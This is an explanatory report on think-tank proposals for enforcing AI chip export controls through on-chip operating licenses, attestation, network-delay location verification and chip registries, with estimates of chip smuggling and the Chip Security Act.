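# CNAS and IAPS proposals for tracking AI chips and verifying their location

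## The 2024 report "Secure, Governable Chips" and its background

An AI chip is a specialized processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that data centers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, cited China's military modernization and human rights violations as reasons for the restriction in a statement quoted by the security researcher Rohlf (2024).

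In 2022 the controls covered China and a few countries under arms embargo. By 2025, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS had extended some form of restriction to all but 18 countries, partly because smugglers were evading the earlier rules. Commerce later cancelled that expansion. In early 2026 BIS also began reviewing applications to export certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them (Yang and Shah, 2026, *BIS’s New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips*).

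All of these rules govern sales. An export license names a buyer and a destination, but BIS cannot tell from it where the chip is a year later, since the buyer can resell it, move it or rent it out. The rules also have gaps. In June 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that unclear licensing rules had let American firms sell an unknown number of chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (FDD 2026).

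Two US think tanks have proposed building part of the enforcement of export controls into the chip. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) works on defense and national security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has a Compute Policy team whose work includes technical ways to enforce export controls. CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* in collaboration with IAPS on January 8, 2024. Onni Aarne, then a consultant at IAPS, wrote the report with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS, according to CNAS's press release (2024).

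### The proposed architecture

Aarne, Fist and Withers argue that broad export controls must cover many countries to work, which reduces US firms' sales and encourages foreign buyers to build supply chains without American parts, and that smuggling continues anyway. As an alternative, they propose on-chip governance mechanisms, which are secure features built into a chip or its associated hardware that let someone check or enforce rules about the chip's use.

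The design centers on a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module first checks that the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware, is genuine and up to date. Requiring the latest version prevents users from keeping vulnerable firmware after the manufacturer has patched a flaw. If the export terms require it, the module then checks for an operating license, a digital key specific to that chip that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

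Later work describes what such a license might contain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is a file with the chip's identity and an expiry date, signed with the regulator's private key and valid for a fixed amount of computation or a fixed time. The chip needs no internet connection, because someone can bring the license to it on a physical drive. RAND, a US research institute, studied a milder version in which the chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a feasibility review of 20 such mechanisms, notes that RAND compared this version with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee.

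In a hypothetical case, a US firm exports 1,000 chips to a data center company in Southeast Asia, with keys that last 90 days. On day 30 the company breaches its export license by selling the chips to a barred buyer. The chips keep working because their keys are still valid. On day 60 the regulator learns of the resale and withholds the next renewal. On day 90 the security module in each chip detects no valid key and the chip stops working, after the barred buyer has had 60 days of use. Keys lasting a week would have cut that to about a month, but they would also have exposed honest customers to a shutdown whenever a renewal arrived late.

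If nobody had noticed the resale, the renewals would have continued, because operating licenses provide no way to detect one. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore say that their mechanisms need a way to track who owns data center AI chips, and some form of inspection to check that nobody has tampered with the chips.

The other half of the architecture concerns what a chip is doing. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose reports an outside party can trust without seeing the user's data. Remote attestation delivers those reports as cryptographic proof, sent over a network, of a device's identity and the software it is running. According to Ansari's summary of RAND's account, Nvidia fuses secret keys into the H100 during manufacture, and the chip verifies the signature on its firmware at start-up and can then issue a signed report on its own state.

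A developer could use attestation to show that a training run stayed below some limit on computation. Software inside the protected environment would count the operations. The chip would sign the total, together with a fingerprint of the counting software, and the regulator would check the signature against the manufacturer's records. The regulator would learn the total and nothing about the model or its training data. Aarne, Fist and Withers thought attestation could provide evidence for the reports on large training runs that an executive order of October 2023 required from US developers. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) They also thought it could later help verify international agreements.

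### Adversaries, stages and recommendations

How strong the hardware has to be depends on who holds it. Aarne, Fist and Withers use "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a regulation. They distinguish three settings.

A minimally adversarial holder has little interest in attacking the hardware, so signed firmware and ordinary commercial protections may be enough. A covertly adversarial holder would cheat but wants to avoid discovery, so the chip should be tamper-evident, meaning that physical interference leaves lasting traces, and inspectors must be able to check for them on site. An openly adversarial holder, such as a buyer of smuggled chips in a country that admits no American inspectors, does not mind discovery. Traces are useless against such a holder, so the chip has to be tamper-proof, meaning that physical interference fails.

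The proposed rollout follows the same progression. In the short term, manufacturers would send exported chips a firmware update that adds an early form of operating license tied to the terms of the export license. Aarne, Fist and Withers present this as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion, not as a reason to approve riskier ones. Tamper-evident devices would come next, and later chip generations would move toward full tamper-proofing, reducing the need for inspections.

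"Secure, Governable Chips" estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years of committed technical work to develop adequate hardware security. New chips would then have to replace old ones, and Ansari, citing the report, adds another 4 years until deployment is wide enough. On these estimates, if the firms had started in January 2024, the chips would be in widespread use between mid-2029 and the start of 2032.

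Most of the recommendations are meant to get the firms to start. The White House would issue an executive order creating a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data center AI chips. The Commerce Department would offer "advance export market commitments", promising chip designers better access to foreign markets if they build a specified set of security features. The idea adapts the advance market commitments that governments have used for vaccines, in which a guaranteed buyer gives firms a reason to do the research. The reward would require no public money, because the government would be restoring sales that its export controls had blocked. Aarne, Fist and Withers list a relaxed presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China as one possible reward.

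That incentive depends on the restrictions staying in place until a firm has earned their removal. The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in 2026 already offers some of the relief that firms were meant to get in return for their commitments. According to Yang and Shah, the review sets strict criteria on chip performance and availability, requires detailed certifications, and bars listed entities and prohibited end uses.

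The report also proposes that the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency run bug bounties and red-teaming programs, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses. A public prize for breaking the security features of today's AI chips would be an early step. The Commerce Department would grant export licenses for each destination based on the features a device has been shown to have. The State and Commerce Departments would coordinate standards with allies, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Only a few countries would need to agree, because not many take part in making the most advanced chips.

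### How much of the technology exists

"Secure, Governable Chips" says that much of the required functionality is already widely used, including on cutting-edge AI chips. For example, iPhones refuse unauthorized applications, Google remotely verifies that chips in its data centers are uncompromised, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. But Aarne, Fist and Withers caution that commercial versions of these features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a buyer of smuggled chips may be such an attacker.

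RAND's researchers found the same gap in the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU). Its attestation and secure start-up are meant to let customers share a cloud provider's machines without exposing their data. In a passage quoted by Ansari, RAND says these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The chip also has counters for operations performed, memory access and power use, which a licensing scheme could adapt. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest option but also the weakest, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

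Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (April 2024) examines the first stage of the rollout more closely. It sets out a minimal operating license that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. The chip needs three fairly common features. It must verify that firmware is genuine, block a return to older versions that lack the license check, and have secure memory that survives a loss of power, to record which licenses it has used. Petrie estimates that chips with all three could support the scheme within a year. The paper does not test the design on working hardware, and Petrie concedes that it remains open to physical attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates licenses of this kind on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". Security cameras and similar measures might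 compensate for this weakness, but only where someone has physical access to the site.

Rohlf, who reviewed the CNAS and RAND reports together, argues that a programming error shared by every chip's license check would be easier to exploit at scale than a weakness that requires extracting a unique key from each chip with custom equipment. An attacker with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys, but would need to find the shared error only once. Rohlf expects a state to invest far more in finding such an error than anyone has invested in breaking into iPhones, so the iPhone's good security record is weak evidence that the chips would be secure. CNAS proposes mandatory updates to fix newly found flaws, but these help less than they seem to, because an attacker who can skip the license check no longer has to install the patch.

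Petrie's later design is meant to make a cheap general attack harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across future chips, each of which checks for authorization separately and controls a piece of essential circuitry. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that a block this small has room for defenses against an attacker who reads secrets from its power consumption or disrupts it with voltage spikes. Any mistake in the block's design would also be present in every copy.

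Ansari's ratings, from April 2026, show a gap between existing technology and what the CNAS plan needs. Ansari rates attestation that builds on existing commercial features as "near-term", meaning that it takes engineering but no fundamental research. Hardware off-switches, remote disablement and attestation that can resist a hostile state get "requires R&D", the grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also reports that protected environments on GPUs did not yet cover workloads spread over several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that support would come. This is a problem for frontier training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of chips. The lower end of the CNAS development estimate, counted from publication, had passed nine months before the ratings. The estimate assumed a serious effort by the chip firms, so the delay may reflect missing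 incentives more than bad engineering judgment.

Ansari nonetheless thinks perfect tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. Even a state with a specialized laboratory cannot economically cut open and rewire thousands of chips one at a time, so it is enough that cheating costs more than compliance or leaves evidence for inspectors. This argument is persuasive for chips under an agreement that provides for inspections. It helps much less with export controls, which Aarne, Fist and Withers call an especially promising application in the near term, because nobody inspects a smuggled chip. In that case the mechanism has to resist tampering on its own, and whether it does depends on the cost of attacking each chip.

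Andreas Schumacher makes a different criticism in *Trusted Chips*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. He argues that policymakers have grouped separate goals, including export control, cybersecurity, secure supply and protection against unfair trade, under one label. These goals need different chips, tools and standards of success. An export control agency might accept 95 percent compliance, but a weapons program needs more. Schumacher mentions "secure and governable AI chips" as one extension of the idea, and insists that export control is an outbound problem, in which the task is to keep products from adversaries, not to assure Americans that the products they buy are sound.

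Much of this criticism does not apply to the CNAS proposal. Schumacher points out that security features are technically infeasible for much of the 70 to 80 percent of the semiconductor market made up of products such as sensors and power components, but Aarne, Fist and Withers mainly cover data center AI chips, which are expensive and few in type. The demand for a defined standard of success does apply. A license check that stops 95 percent of diverted chips would be a great improvement on present enforcement, but if the remaining 5 percent have a flaw that all the chips share, the percentage stopped will soon fall.

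### The kill-switch objection

If the engineering succeeds, a government or company could turn off computers that belong to someone in another country, and many critics object to that power more than to any technical weakness. Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), see the appeal of remote enforcement and suggest that it could "digitize" export controls, but warn that it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, partly because the mechanism could itself become a security risk. Ansari considers the main obstacle political, because the power to disable chips gives its holder leverage over every country that imports them, and many governments will refuse to accept that.

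Two cases offer some evidence of how foreign buyers react to possible American control over a product. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulator cited claims from US experts that the chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. Nvidia denied having installed any back door. Beijing had its own reasons to promote domestic chips, so the episode is poor evidence of how neutral customers would react. CSIS also points to US allies, including Spain and Switzerland, that have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because of American control of its embedded software. Cost and a wish for strategic autonomy also played a role in those decisions.

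Aarne, Fist and Withers anticipated this criticism and argued that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure "back doors". The user proves a claim to the regulator, who sees only the proof. The operating license works openly, like the key that unlocks paid software, and some commercial hardware already has one. In a follow-up that CNAS (2024) published that December, Fist contrasted two designs to argue that whether a mechanism deserves trust depends on the quality of its design. Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, protects the customer's data and deters theft. The Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency backed in the 1990s, would have given the government access to encryption keys in consumer devices, and it met a backlash in the United States and abroad.

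The reply in "Secure, Governable Chips" addresses the fear of surveillance well. It addresses the fear of being cut off less well, because the whole purpose of an operating license is to make it possible to stop the chip. Even with an open and well-built license, a foreign customer depends on a renewal that Washington could withhold in a trade dispute. The report's strongest argument is that a customer who would otherwise get no chips under a broad export ban may prefer chips that come with a license. That argument is weaker in countries that can already buy chips without one.

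Sharing control of the key would answer the objection more directly. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to make a license require approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments, though nobody has worked out the design in detail. US legislators have so far avoided off switches. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips, in its draft form prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS.

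## How IAPS proposes to check a chip's location by network delay

An operating license can stop a resold chip only if the regulator learns of the resale. In April 2024 IAPS published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe a way to find out. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, times the reply and calculates how far away the chip could be. The check gives nobody the power to switch a chip off, so much of the kill-switch objection does not apply to it. Brass and Aarne mention "region locking", which would disable or slow any chip whose location nobody could verify, as a separate feature that regulators might add.

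### Why the paper rejects GPS and cell towers

Many devices find their own position by GPS and report it. GPS can be accurate to about 3 meters, but the civilian signal is unencrypted and easy to fake. Brass and Aarne cite researchers at the University of Texas at Austin who used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Another team faked GPS signals for about $200. Satellite signals may also fail to reach chips inside a data center. Receivers that resist faking usually need several antennas or other extra hardware, and an AI chip has little room for it.

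Mobile networks can use cell towers to locate a phone to within 50 to 500 meters, and websites often guess a visitor's location from their IP address. Using cell towers would typically require an antenna on the chip, and both methods rely on public systems that attackers have long known how to manipulate. Brass and Aarne think such methods are good enough for checking on a company that is very afraid of getting caught, but not on a determined smuggler.

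Network delay is much less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km. Its advantage is that it relies on a physical limit, since no chip owner can send a signal faster than light.

### How the check works

A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and sends it back. The landmark verifies the signature, because otherwise any computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. The landmark also records how long the exchange took. It can do all the timekeeping, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock.

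Brass and Aarne expect the security modules already on Nvidia and AMD chips could handle this after a firmware update. But most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone. According to an unsigned technical memo that builds on the paper and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the ordinary processor in the same server has to carry the messages. The design must prevent that processor from copying the chip's key or using the key remotely.

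Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, which gives the maximum distance:

D = 200T

Here D is the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark in kilometers, and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. In practice, a landmark can measure the round-trip time and halve it to get T. If the chip were farther away than D, the signal could not have arrived so soon. The chip may well be nearer, because cables bend and routers add delay.

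Brass and Aarne give an example with a landmark in Osaka, using real measurements between data centers. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the one-way time is 4.665 ms. The chip must therefore be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company instead resells the chip to a barred buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 ms, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. That range includes Shanghai, but also Tokyo and the rest of Japan. The reading gives the regulator a reason to investigate, but does not prove that the chip is in China.

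The Tokyo result excludes China by less than 30 km. The reading was 933 km, and China's nearest point to Osaka, where Jilin province meets Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km away. Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka, so detours and equipment account for more than half of the reading.

The result also assumes that the signal travels through fiber. Radio and laser links can carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and Brass and Aarne suggest using that stricter figure if such links become a serious concern. At that speed, the Tokyo reading allows a distance of about 1,400 km, slightly more than the distance from Osaka to Shanghai, so the reading no longer rules out China.

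A nearer landmark, such as one in Tokyo, would solve the problem. The closest Chinese territory to Tokyo is about 1,080 km away, so a one-way time below 3.6 ms would rule out China even at the stricter speed. Without nearby landmarks, many chips would fail the check even though their owners had reported their location truthfully. Brass and Aarne applied the stricter speed to real ping times and concluded that the check might fail to show that a chip was close in more than half of cases, because ordinary internet traffic is too slow.

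### Finding a chip and ruling out a country

The Osaka example only shows how to test whether a chip could be in a forbidden country. Finding a chip when nobody knows where it might be is much harder, and Brass and Aarne leave that problem unsolved. To turn a delay into a position, the regulator must know something about the route, and internet routes are irregular. In one example, a packet from Moscow to New York goes through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covers 11,050 km instead of 7,500. The average round trip takes about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away.

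One sufficiently fast reply is enough to rule out a country. If the regulator treats every slow reply as unverified, an owner who deliberately delays the chip's replies only attracts attention. Brass and Aarne think this location check is feasible now and probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

The circle around the landmark must not reach the nearest forbidden country. In the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, a few landmarks per continent or region would probably be enough. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need more closely spaced landmarks, each covering a major city or a subregion. Places near a border remain difficult. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so even a landmark in Gdansk would have to measure a one-way time of less than half a millisecond to rule out Russia.

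### Security against a capable adversary

Brass and Aarne accept that their method will not always work against a capable adversary, who can distort the timing, compromise landmarks or extract a chip's key. They argue that an imperfect check still catches careless smugglers and makes smuggling more expensive for the others. They compare it to a spam filter, which people rely on even though sophisticated senders get past it.

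IAPS also proposes two ways to strengthen the check. The first is a chip registry, a central record of each chip's identity, owner and declared location, which would let regulators compare a reading with a specific address. A smuggler would then need chips registered close to their real location. The second is to put more landmarks near high-risk places, which would shrink the circles, although an adversary could more easily attack landmarks on its own territory.

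The comparison with spam filters fits small resellers better than large buyers. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS says that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time. A buyer of 10,000 can spend far more on deceiving a regulator than a buyer of five. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) argues instead that large projects are easier to deter because they would have to falsify the location of thousands of chips. Which view is right depends on whether a deception that works for one chip also works for the others in the same building.

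### Two different cost estimates

Brass and Aarne estimate that their scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They think several dozen landmark servers at most would be enough. In a footnote, they give "extremely tentative" figures of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At the top of both ranges, 40 servers would cost $120,000 to set up and $260,000 a year to run, or $900,000 in total over three years.

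Later figures from IAPS are much higher. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The same annual range appears in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), by Grunewald and Bruna Avellar, an independent researcher who did part of the work as an IAPS fellow. They credit the range to Brass and Aarne, but it does not appear in the 2024 paper. The 2026 paper also gives "under $1 million" as the cost of developing the firmware alone, whereas in the 2024 paper that sum included the servers.

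The later estimate is higher because it assumes more servers and a yearly cost per server roughly 4 to 12 times as high. The extra servers may reflect a more ambitious goal. Brass and Aarne's several dozen landmarks only have to rule out forbidden countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could locate chips worldwide with good accuracy. Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald explain the figure of $25,000 per server. Even $12.5 million a year would be a small expense for Nvidia, so server costs are unlikely to decide whether the scheme goes ahead.

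Estimates of how long implementation would take also differ. IAPS has suggested it could take as little as six months, according to Transformer, while Avellar and Grunewald estimate about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method as highly feasible, but expects it to take two to four years and calls its precision relatively low.

### Tests since 2024

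A small team of data center security experts has demonstrated the method on an Nvidia H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, generalist software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software, using the chip's confidential computing features. Transformer reports that the landmarks ran on Google's cloud service. This suggests that a regulator could rent landmarks instead of building them. The demonstration showed that a current chip can take part in a timed and authenticated exchange, but it did not test how well the method works across thousands of chips or against someone trying to defeat it.

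Evidence on accuracy comes mostly from studies of ordinary computers. The unsigned memo cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes. Sheng and colleagues (2024) achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. In their method, the landmarks first ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. Each landmark then pings the target about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, the one least affected by congestion. Brass and Aarne cite work with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed.

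Supporters of chip tracking quote similar numbers. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, and the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50. But half of all estimates are less accurate than the median, and a regulator checking many thousands of chips would have to deal with the least accurate ones. If 100,000 chips were where their owners said they were and 1 percent failed a check, the regulator would get 1,000 false alarms. The memo therefore recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings have persisted for hours or days.

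*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) reports a more direct test, which used rented cloud GPUs to check whether network delays matched the locations the providers claimed. For an Nvidia B200, the test used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices. One probe gave a physically impossible reading and was discarded. The rest placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoy cities. The nearest probe recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms, which by the fiber rule puts the machine at most 79 km from that probe.

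With fewer landmarks nearby, the results were worse. For an older V100 chip, 167 probes gave a location within 270 km of the declared site. In another run, on a machine supposedly in Sofia, only 30 of 48 landmarks returned usable times, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Tokyo but not Reykjavik. Having a landmark close by therefore matters more than having many, which supports Brass and Aarne's plan to concentrate them near forbidden countries. Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024) compared ways to choose a small, useful set of landmarks from a larger pool, since measuring from all of them is slow.

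Alpay and Alpay timed the path to the host machine rather than a signed reply from the chip, and their method assumes that the host cooperates. According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade associations object that nobody has validated location checks at a global scale. The Fund replies that such validation is impossible without deployment. Both points are fair, and a trial on a few thousand exported chips would address them better than further debate.

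### Identifying the chip that answers

A fast reply is useful only if it comes from the right chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that the H100 is weakly protected against physical attack, so an adversary could extract its key, leave a decoy near the landmark and move the chip elsewhere. They propose identifying each chip by small manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a stored key.

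The proposed test makes the processing units on a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach it differs slightly from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. Before sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many starting values (seeds). A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply and compare it with the record. Each check would use a new seed so that old answers couldn't be reused.

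Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200 chips with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised that to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100. The sample is small, and they have not shown that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or travels.

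The test's running time is a more serious problem for checking location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1 percent variation is 29 ms, enough time for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fiber and back. Tee and Happel recognize that the computation must take a consistent time and that an adversary must not be able to speed it up. Until the test meets both requirements, fingerprints can help establish which chip answered but add little evidence of where it is.

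Alpay and Alpay made a different fingerprint from the time each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. The fingerprint stayed almost unchanged during six hours at full load and perfectly separated two chips. But those chips were different products, so the test does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

### Alternatives that need new hardware

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) addresses the irregular delays of the public internet. Because of these delays, a verifier has to accept the slowest legitimate reply, and each millisecond of tolerance means a chip could be about 100 km farther away than reported. The paper proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU. A licensed carrier would run a private 5G cell at each approved data center to serve as the landmark.

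In simulations of a cell with one device and no other traffic, almost all honest replies arrived within 2.60 ms of the fastest, compared with 39.28 ms on default 5G. At 100 km per millisecond, this variation could hide about 260 km of distance, down from 3,900 km. In the same simulations, the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. A real system would need new chip packages and a private cell at every site, so it could not help with chips already in use.

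The design also gives a chip that passes a location check a short lease to keep computing, and the chip pauses if the lease expires before it passes another check. The lease is a form of operating license, so it raises the same objection from foreign customers about who controls whether the chip can run.

Another alternative has neighboring machines regularly ping one another instead of measuring their location. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes this system in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. It detects when someone removes one machine but not when someone moves the whole group together, so it is better suited to detecting theft from a data center than the diversion of a complete shipment.

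### What the check misses

A landmark can reach a chip only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore cannot locate chips during shipping and storage, when smugglers can divert them. The regulator would see only that an exported chip had never reported, which is still useful if it has a registry and expects a first report by a certain date.

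A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A delay check would give the same result in both cases.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "high" and its intrusiveness as low, based on their own judgment rather than a trial. They suggest using it as a continuous first check, with video or on-site inspections when a reading looks wrong. In a cost-benefit analysis, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, find delay checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. They similarly recommend combining delay checks with a small number of inspections.

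## Chip tracking against smuggling, from think-tank papers to law and products

The case for tracking chips depends on how many are smuggled. When CNAS and IAPS began studying that question in 2023, the press had reported only small deals, often for a few dozen chips. Erich Grunewald worked on both groups' first papers on the subject, with Michael Aird for IAPS and Tim Fist for CNAS. The CNAS paper, published in October 2023, estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 AI chips into China illegally in 2024.

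Less than two years later, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025), a CNAS working paper, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, more than ten times the earlier estimate for that year. Its range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10 percent of the computing capacity for training AI that China acquired that year, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 40 percent.

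### How the 2025 estimate works

Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range and collects the totals.

In one smuggling method, shell companies outside China buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers, relabel them and ship them to Chinese vendors. The annual total is the number of vendors times the chips each sells per month, times 12. News reports and the authors' searches pointed to about 70 vendors, so the estimate uses a range of 38 to 150. It assumes each vendor sells 17 to 1,000 chips per month.

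In the other route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips in bulk and divert part of the order. In the model, between one and ten such companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40 to 99 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the shell companies mattered in 2024 and a 20 percent chance that both routes mattered. The remaining 5 percent covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong.

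Most of the uncertainty comes from monthly sales per vendor. The high figure for those sales is almost 60 times the low one, compared with about four times for the number of vendors. The shell-company route yields about 7,800 chips a year with both inputs at their lowest and 1.8 million with both at their highest. Middle values of 75 vendors and 130 chips per vendor a month give 117,000 a year, not far from the published median.

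The sales figure is also the easiest part of the estimate to dispute. Grunewald and Fist calculated from news reports that the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 vendors would sell only 14,000 chips a year. They chose a higher figure because some single deals involved 2,000 chips or more, and because the press may miss professional smugglers entirely. But they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to notice large deals, which would make the typical vendor smaller than the news suggests.

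Online listings provide a partial check. The paper counts 57 Chinese listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Among sellers who gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for individual chips. If all 132 listings matched these averages, sellers had roughly 100,000 chips in stock in December 2024. But many sellers gave no figure, and some listings were probably fake. The listings also helped set the number of vendors in the model, so the two results are not independent. Together they are fairly convincing evidence of a trade in the tens of thousands of chips, but the figure of 140,000 is much less certain.

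Better data would have to come from exporters or BIS. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, which gives them little reason to find out where their chips end up. BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, and a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

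### Why a registry needs inspections

In one of those cases, first reported by The Information, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, and rented data center space to hold the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. The chips left for China some weeks later, so an inspector who came soon after delivery would have found them all in place.

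Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require a report whenever more than 100 restricted chips change owner or location abroad within three months. The previous owner would file it by the end of the following month, listing each chip's serial number and the new owner's name and address. BIS would keep the reports in a database. Grunewald and Fist describe this as a leaner version of an earlier proposal that BIS could adopt without new powers or money. CNAS's December 2024 primer, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, pairs a chip registry with inspections.

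A chip registry is useful even though no smuggler will report a shipment to Shenzhen, because it keeps the last address each owner gave, so an inspector knows which chips should be there. Without it, the inspector can count the machines in a room but cannot tell whether another company showed the same machines to another inspector the week before.

Nor does the inspector have to check every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and the inspector looks for n of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

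P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips on the registry and has sold 1,000 of them to a barred buyer. An inspector who looked for 30 serial numbers chosen at random from the registry would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the sale. If the owner had sold only 100 chips, the chance would be 26 percent. These odds hold only if the inspector reads the identity from the chip itself, since anyone can print a new label, and the owner cannot borrow the missing chips back for the visit.

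Delay-based location checks would cover the time between visits. Grunewald and Fist want chip designers to add them through a firmware update and to ask buyers to verify a chip's location within a month of shipment, then regularly afterward. BIS could make this a condition of importing chips. Grunewald and Fist consider manual, one-off checks insufficient because smugglers easily get around them and can combine many small orders into a large cluster once the chips are in China.

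Their other recommendations do not involve the chip. Nvidia and its distributors would investigate buyers more thoroughly. US intelligence agencies would help BIS map smuggling networks. Whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 percent of any penalty, and private citizens could sue violators on the government's behalf. Congress would raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million. According to the paper, penalties for smuggling 2,100 H100s a year would pay for the increase.

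### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, shortly before the working paper came out, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act. The original Senate text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on restricted chips.

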